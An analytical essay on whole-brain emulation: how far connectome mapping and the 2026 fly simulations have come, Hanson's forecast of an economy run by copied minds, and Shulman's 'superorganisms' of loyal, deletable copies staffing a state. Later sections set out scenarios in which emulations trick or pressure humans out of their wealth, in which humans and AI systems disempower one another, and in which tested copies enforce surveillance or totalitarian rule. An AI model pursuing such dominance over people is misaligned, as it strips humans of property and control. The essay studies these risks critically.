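# Whether uploaded human minds should be given power over the world, and the risks of whole-brain emulation

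## What whole-brain emulation is and how far it has come

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a person's brain into a computer. The copy would be a program that reproduces the brain's processing closely enough to behave as that person would, with the same memories, opinions and habits of thought. Writers also call such a program an upload or an em, and they call the person whose brain it copies the original. No human emulation exists. On a strict definition, nobody has emulated an animal either, though several groups have partly emulated worms and flies.

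Whole-brain emulation matters outside neuroscience because people can copy a program and run it on faster hardware. One uploaded mind could in principle become a large population of very fast thinkers. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, raised the resulting political question in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest post for Scientific American. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) summarises Hanson's scenario, in which emulations take over the world economy by running on fast computers and copying themselves.

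Baum thought uploading might bring real advantages, but might also cause humanity to lose control of the world or even go extinct. He thought people should work out what they want before the technology arrives, which he put at "probably several decades or centuries or maybe even longer" away. That was a loose guess, and we can now check it against a fair amount of laboratory work.

### From a living brain to a running program

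The standard plan for making an emulation comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys what laboratories have achieved since 2008.

Researchers first record which neurons fire in the living brain, when, and in response to what, because they will need those recordings to tune the model and check it. The next step destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section under an electron microscope, in enough detail to show single synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another. Software traces every fibre from section to section, and people then correct its mistakes, separating neurons it has fused and rejoining neurons it has split. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons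 in a nervous system and the connections between them.

To turn a connectome into a running simulation, modellers give every neuron an equation. In the simplest one in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming signals push the cell's voltage up, the voltage drains back towards a resting level, and the cell fires and resets if the voltage passes a threshold. This takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. Models that track individual ion channels (the pores that carry current through the cell's membrane) need hundreds or more than a thousand. The program also needs rules for plasticity, the changes in connections that neuroscientists think underlie learning. Without these rules, an emulation presumably couldn't learn anything after its scan.

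Finally, the program needs a body, physical or virtual, that turns events around it into nerve signals and nerve signals into movement. Researchers disagree about how good this body has to be. Some think a person's reflexes, moods and drives depend on the particular limbs and hormones they have lived with. Others reply that people lose limbs, organs and even retinas and remain who they are, so an imperfect body would be enough if the emulated brain can adapt to it.

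Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the chatbot would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information for the chatbot to reconstruct the state of the diarist's brain.

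A model can also have realistic neurons without copying any particular brain. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses of rat cortex. Its builders had no map of a real rat's wiring, so they filled a volume with computer-generated cells at the right densities, connected cells whose branches came close to one another, and pruned the connections until they matched average counts. The result may be a good model of rat cortex in general, but it isn't a copy of any individual rat's. The same is true of the Digital Twin Brain, a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Its wiring comes from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, which is too coarse to show how individual neurons connect. Simulating a brain at this scale is a feat of computing, but the simulation doesn't contain any person's memories.

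It is hard to test whether an emulation has worked, because small errors compound and even an excellent copy would soon depart from the original's exact sequence of firings. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tolerating any deviation smaller than the variation between repeated trials in the same brain. One existing benchmark, ZAPBench, scores models on how well they predict thirty seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a young zebrafish from the ten seconds before. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have suggested testing behaviour instead, by putting a virtual animal in new surroundings and seeing whether observers can tell it from the real one. Behaviour is closer to what most people care about, but a clever simulation could pass this test without emulating the brain.

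### What laboratories have recorded, mapped and simulated

The figures below come from a survey in which Zanichelli and colleagues compared several animals. The last row gives the storage needed for raw images of the whole brain (for the worm, the whole body) at a resolution of ten nanometres.

| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | about 140,000 in the brain | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
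| Largest map showing synapses | whole nervous system, in several animals | whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | about half | tens of thousands | up to 1 million | about 100 from one probe |
| Storage for raw images | 4–12 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2–2.8 billion terabytes) |

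A complete map of the wiring between the worm's roughly 300 neurons has not been enough to emulate it. Biologists published the first map in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing fibres by hand, and have since mapped about ten more animals. Yet the best worm models still reproduce only crawling and some simple responses to the senses. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic locomotion and still aims to add learning and steering by smell or temperature. In 2023, Randi and colleagues found part of the reason for this slow progress. They switched on neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because worm neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses, which a wiring map does not show.

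Recording neural activity is less advanced than mapping the brain. No laboratory has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Young zebrafish come closest, because they are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons. Microscopes can follow some 80% of those neurons, but usually at about one frame per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest cells. In mice, light reaches only the outer millimetre or so of the brain. In humans, the best data come from patients already undergoing surgery. One study with fine silicon probes isolated 596 neurons in eight people, in sessions of ten to twenty minutes.

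Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger, more tangled and harder to trace than a fish larva's. Correcting the software's mistakes in a single mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. In the original release of the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Automation may soon make this checking cheaper. A 2025 preprint on a system called PATHFINDER reported that it made checking 84 times faster, though on high-quality images from one kind of microscope.

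Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The uncompressed images would fill at least an eighth of all the digital storage available in the world in 2025, although existing compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold. No law of physics rules this out, and because dead tissue can be stored, a sufficiently rich sponsor could spread the imaging over a longer period.

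Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle to whole-brain emulation. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion operations a second), which one current graphics processor can supply, but it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, more than that processor has. The Digital Twin Brain ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. Memory and the links between chips limit these machines more than processing speed does, and a human-scale model with biophysically detailed neurons would need one of the largest supercomputers to run in real time.

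The missing data are a harder problem. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and the contacts between them, but very little of the chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse releases, which receptors are on the other side, and how many ion channels of each type a cell has. Hundreds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that alter how whole circuits behave, go almost entirely unrecorded. Few data sets combine activity and wiring from the same individual. Nobody knows how much of this an emulation would need, or whether it could work without the glial cells that surround the neurons.

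Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will probably never be possible. If they are right, a human emulation depends on inferring function from structure. Researchers would have to learn in small animals how a neuron's appearance and chemistry predict its behaviour, then use software to fill in the rest. In an encouraging result from 2021, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, though this is only one property among many, in one brain region.

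### The flies of 2026

On 7 March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell, puts out its proboscis and eats. The next day the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

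The model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and drives a simulated body in the MuJoCo physics engine. The brain had already appeared in a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out. The connection to a body was new, and Eon had not released the code for it. Shiu is now a senior scientist at Eon and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report* with four others, so its favourable account of his model is not independent.

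That model deserves a closer look, because the claim of an upload rests on it. Shiu's group took the FlyWire connectome, a map of one adult female's brain, and gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same threshold and time constants. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* follows from a single rule:

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *W* × *s*(*j*) × *n*(*i*, *j*)

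Here *n* is the number of synapses on the map, *s* is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them (other software had predicted this from the images), and *W* is one constant for the entire brain. The group tuned *W* so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum, then kept *W* fixed.

The model is crude but predicts some behaviour well. Shiu's group tested it on feeding and grooming, comparing its predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. It was right in 91% of 164 cases. But every neuron in the model is silent until someone stimulates it, which is not true of a living brain, and the model omits direct electrical contacts between cells and nearly all the slower chemical signalling. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука,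 the pattern of connections and the number of contacts come from the fly, and everything else is either another model's prediction or one number assigned to the whole brain. The FlyWire map also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so engineers must have supplied the path from Eon's virtual brain to its virtual legs. AboutPharma's *Intelligenza artificiale, Eon Systems simula il cervello di una mosca* took the demonstration for a true copy of a fly's neural activity, but the model has only a real fly's wiring, and its activity is guessed.

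On 3 September 2026, *Cell* published a fuller map, the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, as OKDIARIO's *Un ingeniero conecta un cerebro de mosca de 166.700 neuronas a Coinbase* (2026) reported. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia made the map, which includes the nerve cord, with Google Research, the University of Cambridge and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, also in Cambridge. Specialists had been using an earlier release since 2025. Within days of the *Cell* publication, programmers were using the map to play the shooting game Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and soon afterwards Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

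Much of the behaviour in these demonstrations came from how the programmers wired them. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* describes a version of Doom in which the software turned each frame of the game into signals for cells that the programmer had picked to stand for the fly's senses, and translated the firing of other cells into commands to move and shoot. When the character took a hit, the program stimulated two dopamine-related cells as a stand-in for punishment. Alex Wormuth, an engineer in Oklahoma, later built a fly that trades bitcoin. It receives a price chart as an image on its photoreceptors. If one neuron on the right side fires at least twice a second more than its partner on the left, and a neuron of another type fires at least once, the program proposes to buy. Wormuth called this a designed interface and said that he had not discovered any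 "buy neurons". He added that nobody had shown that the fly learns anything profitable.

By mid-September some people online worried that programmers were torturing a digital fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that nobody had uploaded a fly, giving mostly technical reasons. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how each cell responds to its input. Anyone building a simulation therefore has to guess these values, borrow them from other studies or fit them. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find also lacked a complete loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on one song and could not play others, which means that it was hardly using its eyes. Other projects placed a flexible learning program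 on top of the connectome, or retrained the connectome's own connections until the fly played well. Mineault argued that the connectome is irrelevant in such cases. He regards a full loop through an intact fly connectome as an open research problem.

This seems right, and it also applies to Eon's fly, though less severely. Shiu's brain model does contain information from the real animal and has passed tests it could have failed. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, it is perhaps best described as a partial emulation of two circuits, feeding and grooming, inside a simulation of everything else.

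### How distant a human emulation looks

Eon told reporters that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and eventually a human one. It is unclear how it would get a map of the mouse brain's wiring. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is one cubic millimetre of the brain's nearly five hundred. A project at the Allen Institute aims to image ten cubic millimetres in five years with two large microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Eon could skip the map and generate plausible wiring by statistical rules, but the result, much like Blue Brain's rat simulation, would represent mouse tissue in general rather than one mouse's brain.

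Flies may also make emulation look easier than it would be for people. Mineault notes that fly brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next, and that this wiring largely determines what they do. Learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. A model can get a generic fly's feeding reflex right from synapse counts without capturing anything an individual fly learned, but what a person has learned is most of what anyone would want from an emulation of that person.

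Progress may be faster than in the past. The data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, the cost of tracing a neuron keeps falling, and better software for checking maps could let a large public project map a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more money and talent could make a difference. But these gains are mostly in mapping. Nobody has a working method for getting from structure to function, even in the worm, and there is no trend to extrapolate.

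Baum's range of several decades to centuries therefore still looks reasonable, and the fly work of 2026 doesn't justify shortening it to years. Emulation within decades depends on a modest amount of biological detail proving to be enough. If faithful emulation requires the chemistry of every synapse, it is more likely to take centuries. The evidence to watch for is a model of a worm or fly that predicts what that individual animal will do in situations that weren't used to tune the model, including what the animal has learned. A mouse would come next, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to attract the very large sums that a human one would need.

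## How speed and copying could give emulations economic power

Suppose that researchers eventually emulate a woman who is good at her job. The first emulation would be expensive because of the scan and the modelling, but a second would need only another computer. It would start with her training and experience, so nobody would have to raise or educate it. Robin Hanson, whose book prompted Baum's essay, has been working out since the 1990s how such cheap copying would affect an economy.

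### Copying one lawyer

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes a contract lawyer who learns that someone will pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having more of herself around, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. It might, if its wages covered its hardware and some minimum standard of living. The copy could even borrow the money for its computer and start in debt. Perhaps most emulations would reject this reasoning, but if even a few accepted it, they would keep making copies until pay fell to about the lowest level any one of them would work for. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of that one person.

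The numbers in this example are invented. A country has one million human contract lawyers earning $100,000 a year each, and clients there spend $100 billion a year on contract work whatever the price. Human lawyers quit if their pay drops below $40,000 a year. An emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences 1,000 years, called subjective years, in each calendar year. Its hardware, electricity and cooling cost $5,000 per subjective year, or $5 million per calendar year. It does as much work in a subjective year as a human lawyer does in a calendar year, so one copy supplies 1,000 lawyer-years of work per calendar year.

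| Copies running | Lawyer-years they supply in a calendar year | Human lawyers still working | Pay for one lawyer-year | Left after hardware rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | $100,000 | – |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 million | none | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | none | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 million | none | $5,000 | nothing |

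Copying stops at 20,000 copies, when a year of legal work pays $5,000, just enough to rent the hardware for another copy. A human could still do the work, but only for $5,000 a year. If clients wanted more legal work as the price fell, there would be more copies, but pay would still fall to $5,000 because the cost of hardware sets the wage.

Real emulations would presumably want to earn more than their rent, so copying would stop a little before wages fell that low. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), almost all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 different people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the invented example, pay would then be between $5,000 and $20,000.

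This result depends little on speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one lawyer at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 lawyers at human speed and does as much work. Twenty million copies at human speed would therefore push pay down to the same $5,000. But the fast lawyer finishes sooner, so she can complete a long project or think over a negotiation while a human opponent sleeps.

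In the last row of the table, the 20,000 copies together earn $100 billion a year and pay all of it to the owners of the hardware. Emulations could therefore do nearly all the work in an economy while owning very little of it. They would keep more of their earnings if they made fewer copies. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many members to create, to keep prices up and recover the cost of training. A family that had the only emulated contract lawyer and stopped at 1,000 copies would make a profit of $45 billion a year. Rival emulations would eventually compete this profit away, so the great fortunes would probably go to the earliest families and the people who financed them.

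### From one profession to the world economy

Hanson's 1994 scenario depends on computers matching the brain's processing power well before anyone can write software with human-level intelligence. Emulation would avoid this problem because a mind could be moved to a computer without anyone understanding how it works, just as a program can be moved to a new machine. In this scenario nothing else could replace human thinking, so employers would pay well for copies of it.

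Emulations would borrow money to retrain for any trade where pay exceeded their minimum, and would replace programmers before janitors. Hanson thought their spread across trades would take time, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others. The first emulations would also have human colleagues and equipment built for human speeds, so running very fast might not repay the cost.

Hanson expected most workers to be copies of a very small number of people. If scanning a brain is expensive and copying an emulation is cheap, the first people scanned gain experience and a reputation that latecomers can't match. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In *The Age of Em* most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", his word for all the copies of one original, and in a later interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital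 Economy he spoke of the best few hundred humans. These figures are guesses, but the tendency follows from the low price of copies. An employer who can have the best lawyer for $5,000 has little reason to hire the second best. The exception is trades that reward variety, where Hanson conceded that a crowd of identical people would be at a disadvantage.

Hanson's growth forecast comes from the same mechanism. Factories can make machines quickly, but today's workers take about twenty years to grow up. Once factories can make workers too, the whole economy can grow as fast as factories can build more of everything. *The Age of Em* estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on the history of growth. Hanson doesn't think fast minds would add much to this growth rate, which makes sense if they need proportionally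 more hardware.

Hanson made the historical argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), which looked at the two great accelerations of the past, the arrival of farming and of industry. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he reasoned that a third acceleration on the same pattern would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that a world economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His multipliers give a longer doubling time, about three weeks to three months, and two past events can't support a precise forecast of a third. The factory argument is better because it includes a mechanism, but it assumes that mines, power stations and building sites can keep pace with the factories.

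### Whether people could live on their investments

Once an emulation will do any job for the price of its hardware, biological humans can't earn a living. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016), Hanson expects them to retire, live comfortably on their investments in the emulation economy, and control most of the Earth outside a few dense cities. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total grows so fast that they get richer anyway. If the economy doubled every month and an investment grew at the same rate, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year.

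In a conversation that the economist Bryan Caplan reported in *What the Future Holds*, he and Hanson came close to agreeing that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, while humans, by then a small minority, might go on consuming far more than that. Writing later for Econlib (2016), Caplan thought it bizarre that Hanson called people in this position "marginalized".

This forecast applies only to people who own something. Hanson assumed in 1994 that most wealth consists of people's ability to work, and emulations would destroy that wealth. He advised readers to buy shares in mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. He also acknowledged that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Baum quotes a stronger claim from the book, that humans who own no part of the new economy are "likely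 to starve".

Baum disagrees about the owners. In his Scientific American essay, he argued that such clever uploads would likely find a way to take all of humans' income, and that humans would go extinct without some sort of welfare. In his review of the book, he adds that emulations could "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" people out of their wealth.

Hanson expects property to survive for several reasons. Most societies contain groups that could seize everyone else's possessions if they acted together, but they rarely do. In 1994 he wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they would then have to wonder which group would be next. In *Human Legacies* he compares future humans to today's retirees, whom younger workers seldom kill for their money. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Carl Shulman's paper about groups of emulations willing to be deleted for a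 common cause, Hanson argues that emulations would want enforceable property rights to stop the copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, develops this reasoning for artificial intelligence in general. He notes that the other 49 US states could change the constitution to confiscate Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and would win any war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. His example is Bolshevik Russia from 1918 to 1921, where production collapsed after the government took over industry and requisitioned crops. Assadi thinks AI systems that own property would fear the same result. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, covers the same argument and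 the objections to it.

Assadi says the argument fails if one system is strong enough to need nobody else, if the stronger parties coordinate well enough to do without property rules, or if they can agree on a rule that protects only themselves. He thinks confiscation is most likely when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a much weaker one, as happened when British colonists reached Tasmania.

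Hanson's emulation economy looks uncomfortably like that case. Emulations live in hot, crowded cities where humans can't comfortably go. About 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. These clans know one another very well and discriminate against everyone else. In 1994, Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he urged that uploads live and work among ordinary people. In his later forecast, the two populations live apart, though *The Age of Em* still recommends mixing their institutions.

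However, Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible after a subjective century or two of work and then retire to slow speeds, which cost less. At 1,000 times human speed, such a career would last five to eleven weeks. A working emulation that hoped to retire would therefore soon need its savings to be safe, and a rule allowing the fast to rob the slow would threaten it too. This seems to me the best argument on Hanson's side, although the many copies he expects to exist for a single task and then end would have no such motive.

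Trade between humans and emulations would probably not supply the missing motive. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AI systems each have reason to disempower or destroy the other. They argue that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages would reduce the danger. But Assadi notes that they assume AI systems will want to buy human labour. In Hanson's economy, human labour is worth about as much as the rent of a computer, so emulations would lose little by not trading with human workers.

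Baum's position needs assumptions too. If a human in a negotiation takes eight hours to sleep before answering an offer, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has almost a subjective year to prepare its next move. This gives it a large advantage over a human who negotiates alone, but a rich human could hire an emulated lawyer, for $5,000 per subjective year in the invented example. For the owners to lose everything, their advisers would have to be disloyal, incompetent, or colluding with the other side. That is a real possibility with so few clans, because copies of the same original might well be advising both parties.

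Humans could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. Governments often raise taxes, inflate currencies and regulate industries without stopping investment. The Alaska argument is about outright confiscation, so it gives less reason to rule out a tax on human-owned assets that rises a little each subjective decade. Hanson's forecast of a comfortable retirement for humans assumes either that they keep enough influence over tax laws or that emulations with their own investments resist such taxes.

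Taxation could equally well support people who own nothing. Hanson thought that politicians who felt obliged to act should tax uploads and their copies, rather than ban them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. In the invented example, suppose the government charges $1,000 for each subjective year of emulated work. Emulations that earn only their rent can't pay the tax, so their wage has to rise to $6,000. Clients then buy 16.7 million lawyer-years instead of 20 million, and the tax raises $16.7 billion, enough to give each of the million displaced lawyers $16,700 a year. Growth would make this easier. If the economy doubled every month for a year, a 0.1% tax on output would then raise about four times the world's present output.

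Welfare for humans would therefore be affordable, but voters would have to keep supporting it. Hanson noted that if each copy is counted separately, a tax on uploads takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might turn uploads against humans.

Even humans whose property is secure might be unable to afford what they need. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* Hanson argued that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours, though the neighbours might outbid them for scarce things such as land with a sea view. He expects emulations to leave most of the Earth alone, apart from securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. But an economy that doubled every month would soon need a great deal of energy, and humans would have to bid against emulations for the land and fuel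 needed to produce food.

On balance, Baum's claim that emulations would take everything is too strong. That would happen only if rival clans cooperated against humans or humans had no trustworthy help. His doubts about the long run are better founded. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, with wars and revolutions as the main danger to humans. But emulations would experience that time as thousands of years, which is a long time for any system of property to last. The two accounts hardly differ for people without assets, who survive if someone supports them.

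### Where the model breaks

Expensive hardware would prevent this process from starting. In the example, nobody would copy the lawyer if a subjective year cost more than $100,000 to run. Present machines cost far more. Running the Digital Twin Brain for one simulated year, at its best reported speed and an assumed $2 an hour for each graphics processor, would cost about $16 billion. Efficient designs could cost far less. A simple mouse-brain model needs only one processor's worth of arithmetic, so a human brain might need about 1,200 processors, at around $20 million a year, excluding the cost of enough memory. At that price, a company might emulate a brilliant trader but would still hire human lawyers.

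Limits on speed would affect what emulations could do with their labour more than they would affect the wage model, since slow copies can replace fast ones. Hanson assumes that cost stays proportional to speed up to at least a million times the human rate, but nobody has built anything that could test this. Signals also take time to travel, and he estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet without noticeable delay. Much work also involves waiting. At that speed, a lawyer whose human client takes a day to reply waits nearly three subjective years, unless she pauses or takes on other clients. Counting her output as 1,000 lawyer-years therefore overstates what she would achieve in any job that depends on slow people, experiments or machines.

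A legal cap on copying would keep wages up for as long as governments could enforce it, but the table shows why enforcement would be difficult. With a limit of 1,000 copies, an extra, illegal copy would earn $45,000 above its rent in each subjective year, or $45 million in a calendar year. Hanson thought that only strong global coordination, backed by intensive surveillance, could enforce such a limit.

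Economists also disagree about whether full automation must lower wages. In an earlier model, from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making workers more productive. Later they replace people so thoroughly that wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Trammell and Korinek agree that full automation of production would greatly speed up growth and shrink labour's share of income, but they find that wages could rise or fall, because a small share of a rapidly growing output may still be a large amount. The outcome depends partly on natural resources. If the materials for computers ran short, hardware would cost more to rent, and emulations could command higher wages.

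The greatest threat to the model is cheaper labour from de novo AI, which doesn't copy any particular brain. If such a system did contract work for $2,000 per lawyer-year, pay would fall to $2,000, and no one would run an emulated lawyer whose hardware cost $5,000. Hanson agrees that the emulation era would probably end once human-level AI was available at competitive prices, but he thought this AI would arrive much later than emulation. In *The Age of Em*, AI research is less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations appear.

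He based that expectation on conversations. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace the typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level, while emulation would need roughly one. AI has since progressed faster than he forecast. In January 2026, Assadi wrote that the most advanced AI systems beat almost all employees of leading technology companies at competitive programming, although he thought they could not yet completely replace even junior developers. AI systems have improved since then. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson speculated that the computers of the day might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if someone could write the software. Language models built without scanning anyone's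 brain now draft and review contracts.

If human emulation is still decades away, the first emulated workers will enter a labour market in which software already does much of what Hanson expected them to do. They would find work where people still outperform that software, or where a client wants a particular person's judgement. That could still make a few of the people they were copied from very rich, but the emulation economy would be much smaller than the one in *The Age of Em*.

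## How groups of identical copies could take political control

Even dictators depend on other people to command their troops, collect taxes and succeed them when they die, and any of these people may refuse, steal or plot. A clan of emulations that earned most of an economy's wages would face the same problem if it tried to govern through outsiders. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a government could avoid this by filling all those posts with copies of a few people whose loyalty it had tested.

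Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related emulations whose members will accept their own deletion for the group's aims. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared such groups to social insects. He first argues that superorganisms would outcompete other emulations, then asks what they could do with a state. His answer to that question matters more for politics and could be right even if the first argument is wrong.

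### Why accepting deletion would pay

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored or distracted. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it worked best. For a short job, the owner would start a copy from that state, let it finish, delete it, and run a fresh copy on the same hardware for the next job. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and copies started from a new snapshot of it would then do the work in short pieces. Shulman guesses that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs", expects them to do most of the work, and estimates the saving at a factor of two or three.

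Shulman expects larger gains from experiments in training. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, though he thinks most such alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. These experiments would involve deleting enormous numbers of copies. That may wrong the copies, and most people would resist deletion in their place.

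A group could also use copying to produce loyal members. It would put copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor their software as it runs. Every later copy of that state would start with the same motives, so the results would apply to all of them at first. Experience might then change a copy's values, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had drifted far.

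Some people might already be willing to be deleted and replaced by a saved copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Someone who holds the first view might regard deletion, followed by replacement from last night's snapshot, as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might believe that deletion is death and still accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept death for their country. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another. If A plans to split into B and C and values both equally, A gets more of what it wants when B and C each value the other as much as themselves.

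Competition would then drive ordinary emulations out of the market. In the invented example of the contract lawyers, copying stopped when pay for a year of legal work fell to $5,000, the rent on the hardware. If a superorganism gets 20% more work out of the same hardware, it can keep adding copies until pay falls to about $4,170. An ordinary emulated lawyer would then lose about $830 a year and have to stop. A superorganism could also protect its profits without courts, because its members would choose not to make unauthorised copies of themselves.

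If one country banned all this, a neighbour that allowed it, with an economy doubling every few weeks, might soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their own bans to keep up, or the leading country might impose its values on them by force.

### A government staffed by copies

Once a government had a few saved states of uploaded minds that it trusted, it could copy them billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. Each copy would serve for a short time before a fresh one replaced it. Governments today are held in check partly because soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd and officials might leak information or delay carrying out orders. A government staffed by copies could test for this in advance by staging such situations for test copies and discarding any saved state whose copies hesitated.

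Shulman imagines enough of these copies to assign one to monitor each of the other residents. That would be expensive. If workers earn only their hardware rent, giving each one a full-time monitor that runs at the same speed would use half of all the hardware. A state with rivals couldn't afford this for long, although random checks might achieve much of the same effect for much less money.

The copies would also need to be loyal to something other than themselves. A man who seized power because he wanted it for himself might produce a million copies who each want it for themselves. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* similarly argued that shared values don't create a superorganism if the shared value is that the individual comes first. Copying a devoted subordinate avoids this problem but makes the whole state depend on one person's character. If he would disobey an order that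 nobody thought to test him on, the entire army might disobey it at once.

The same staff could protect a liberal constitution. If several parties jointly chose and tested the saved states, and picked people committed to free elections and to obeying the courts, the resulting generals wouldn't stage a coup, and nobody would have time to corrupt them. Shulman lists this use alongside a ban on weapons of mass destruction, limits on experiments with emulations, and "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The outcome depends on who chooses the saved states and what the copied people are loyal to. Even a well-meant choice could preserve a mistake. Enforcers loyal to the United States constitution of 1789 would have to return escaped slaves to their owners, so they would be dangerous unless they were equally loyal to its amendment procedure.

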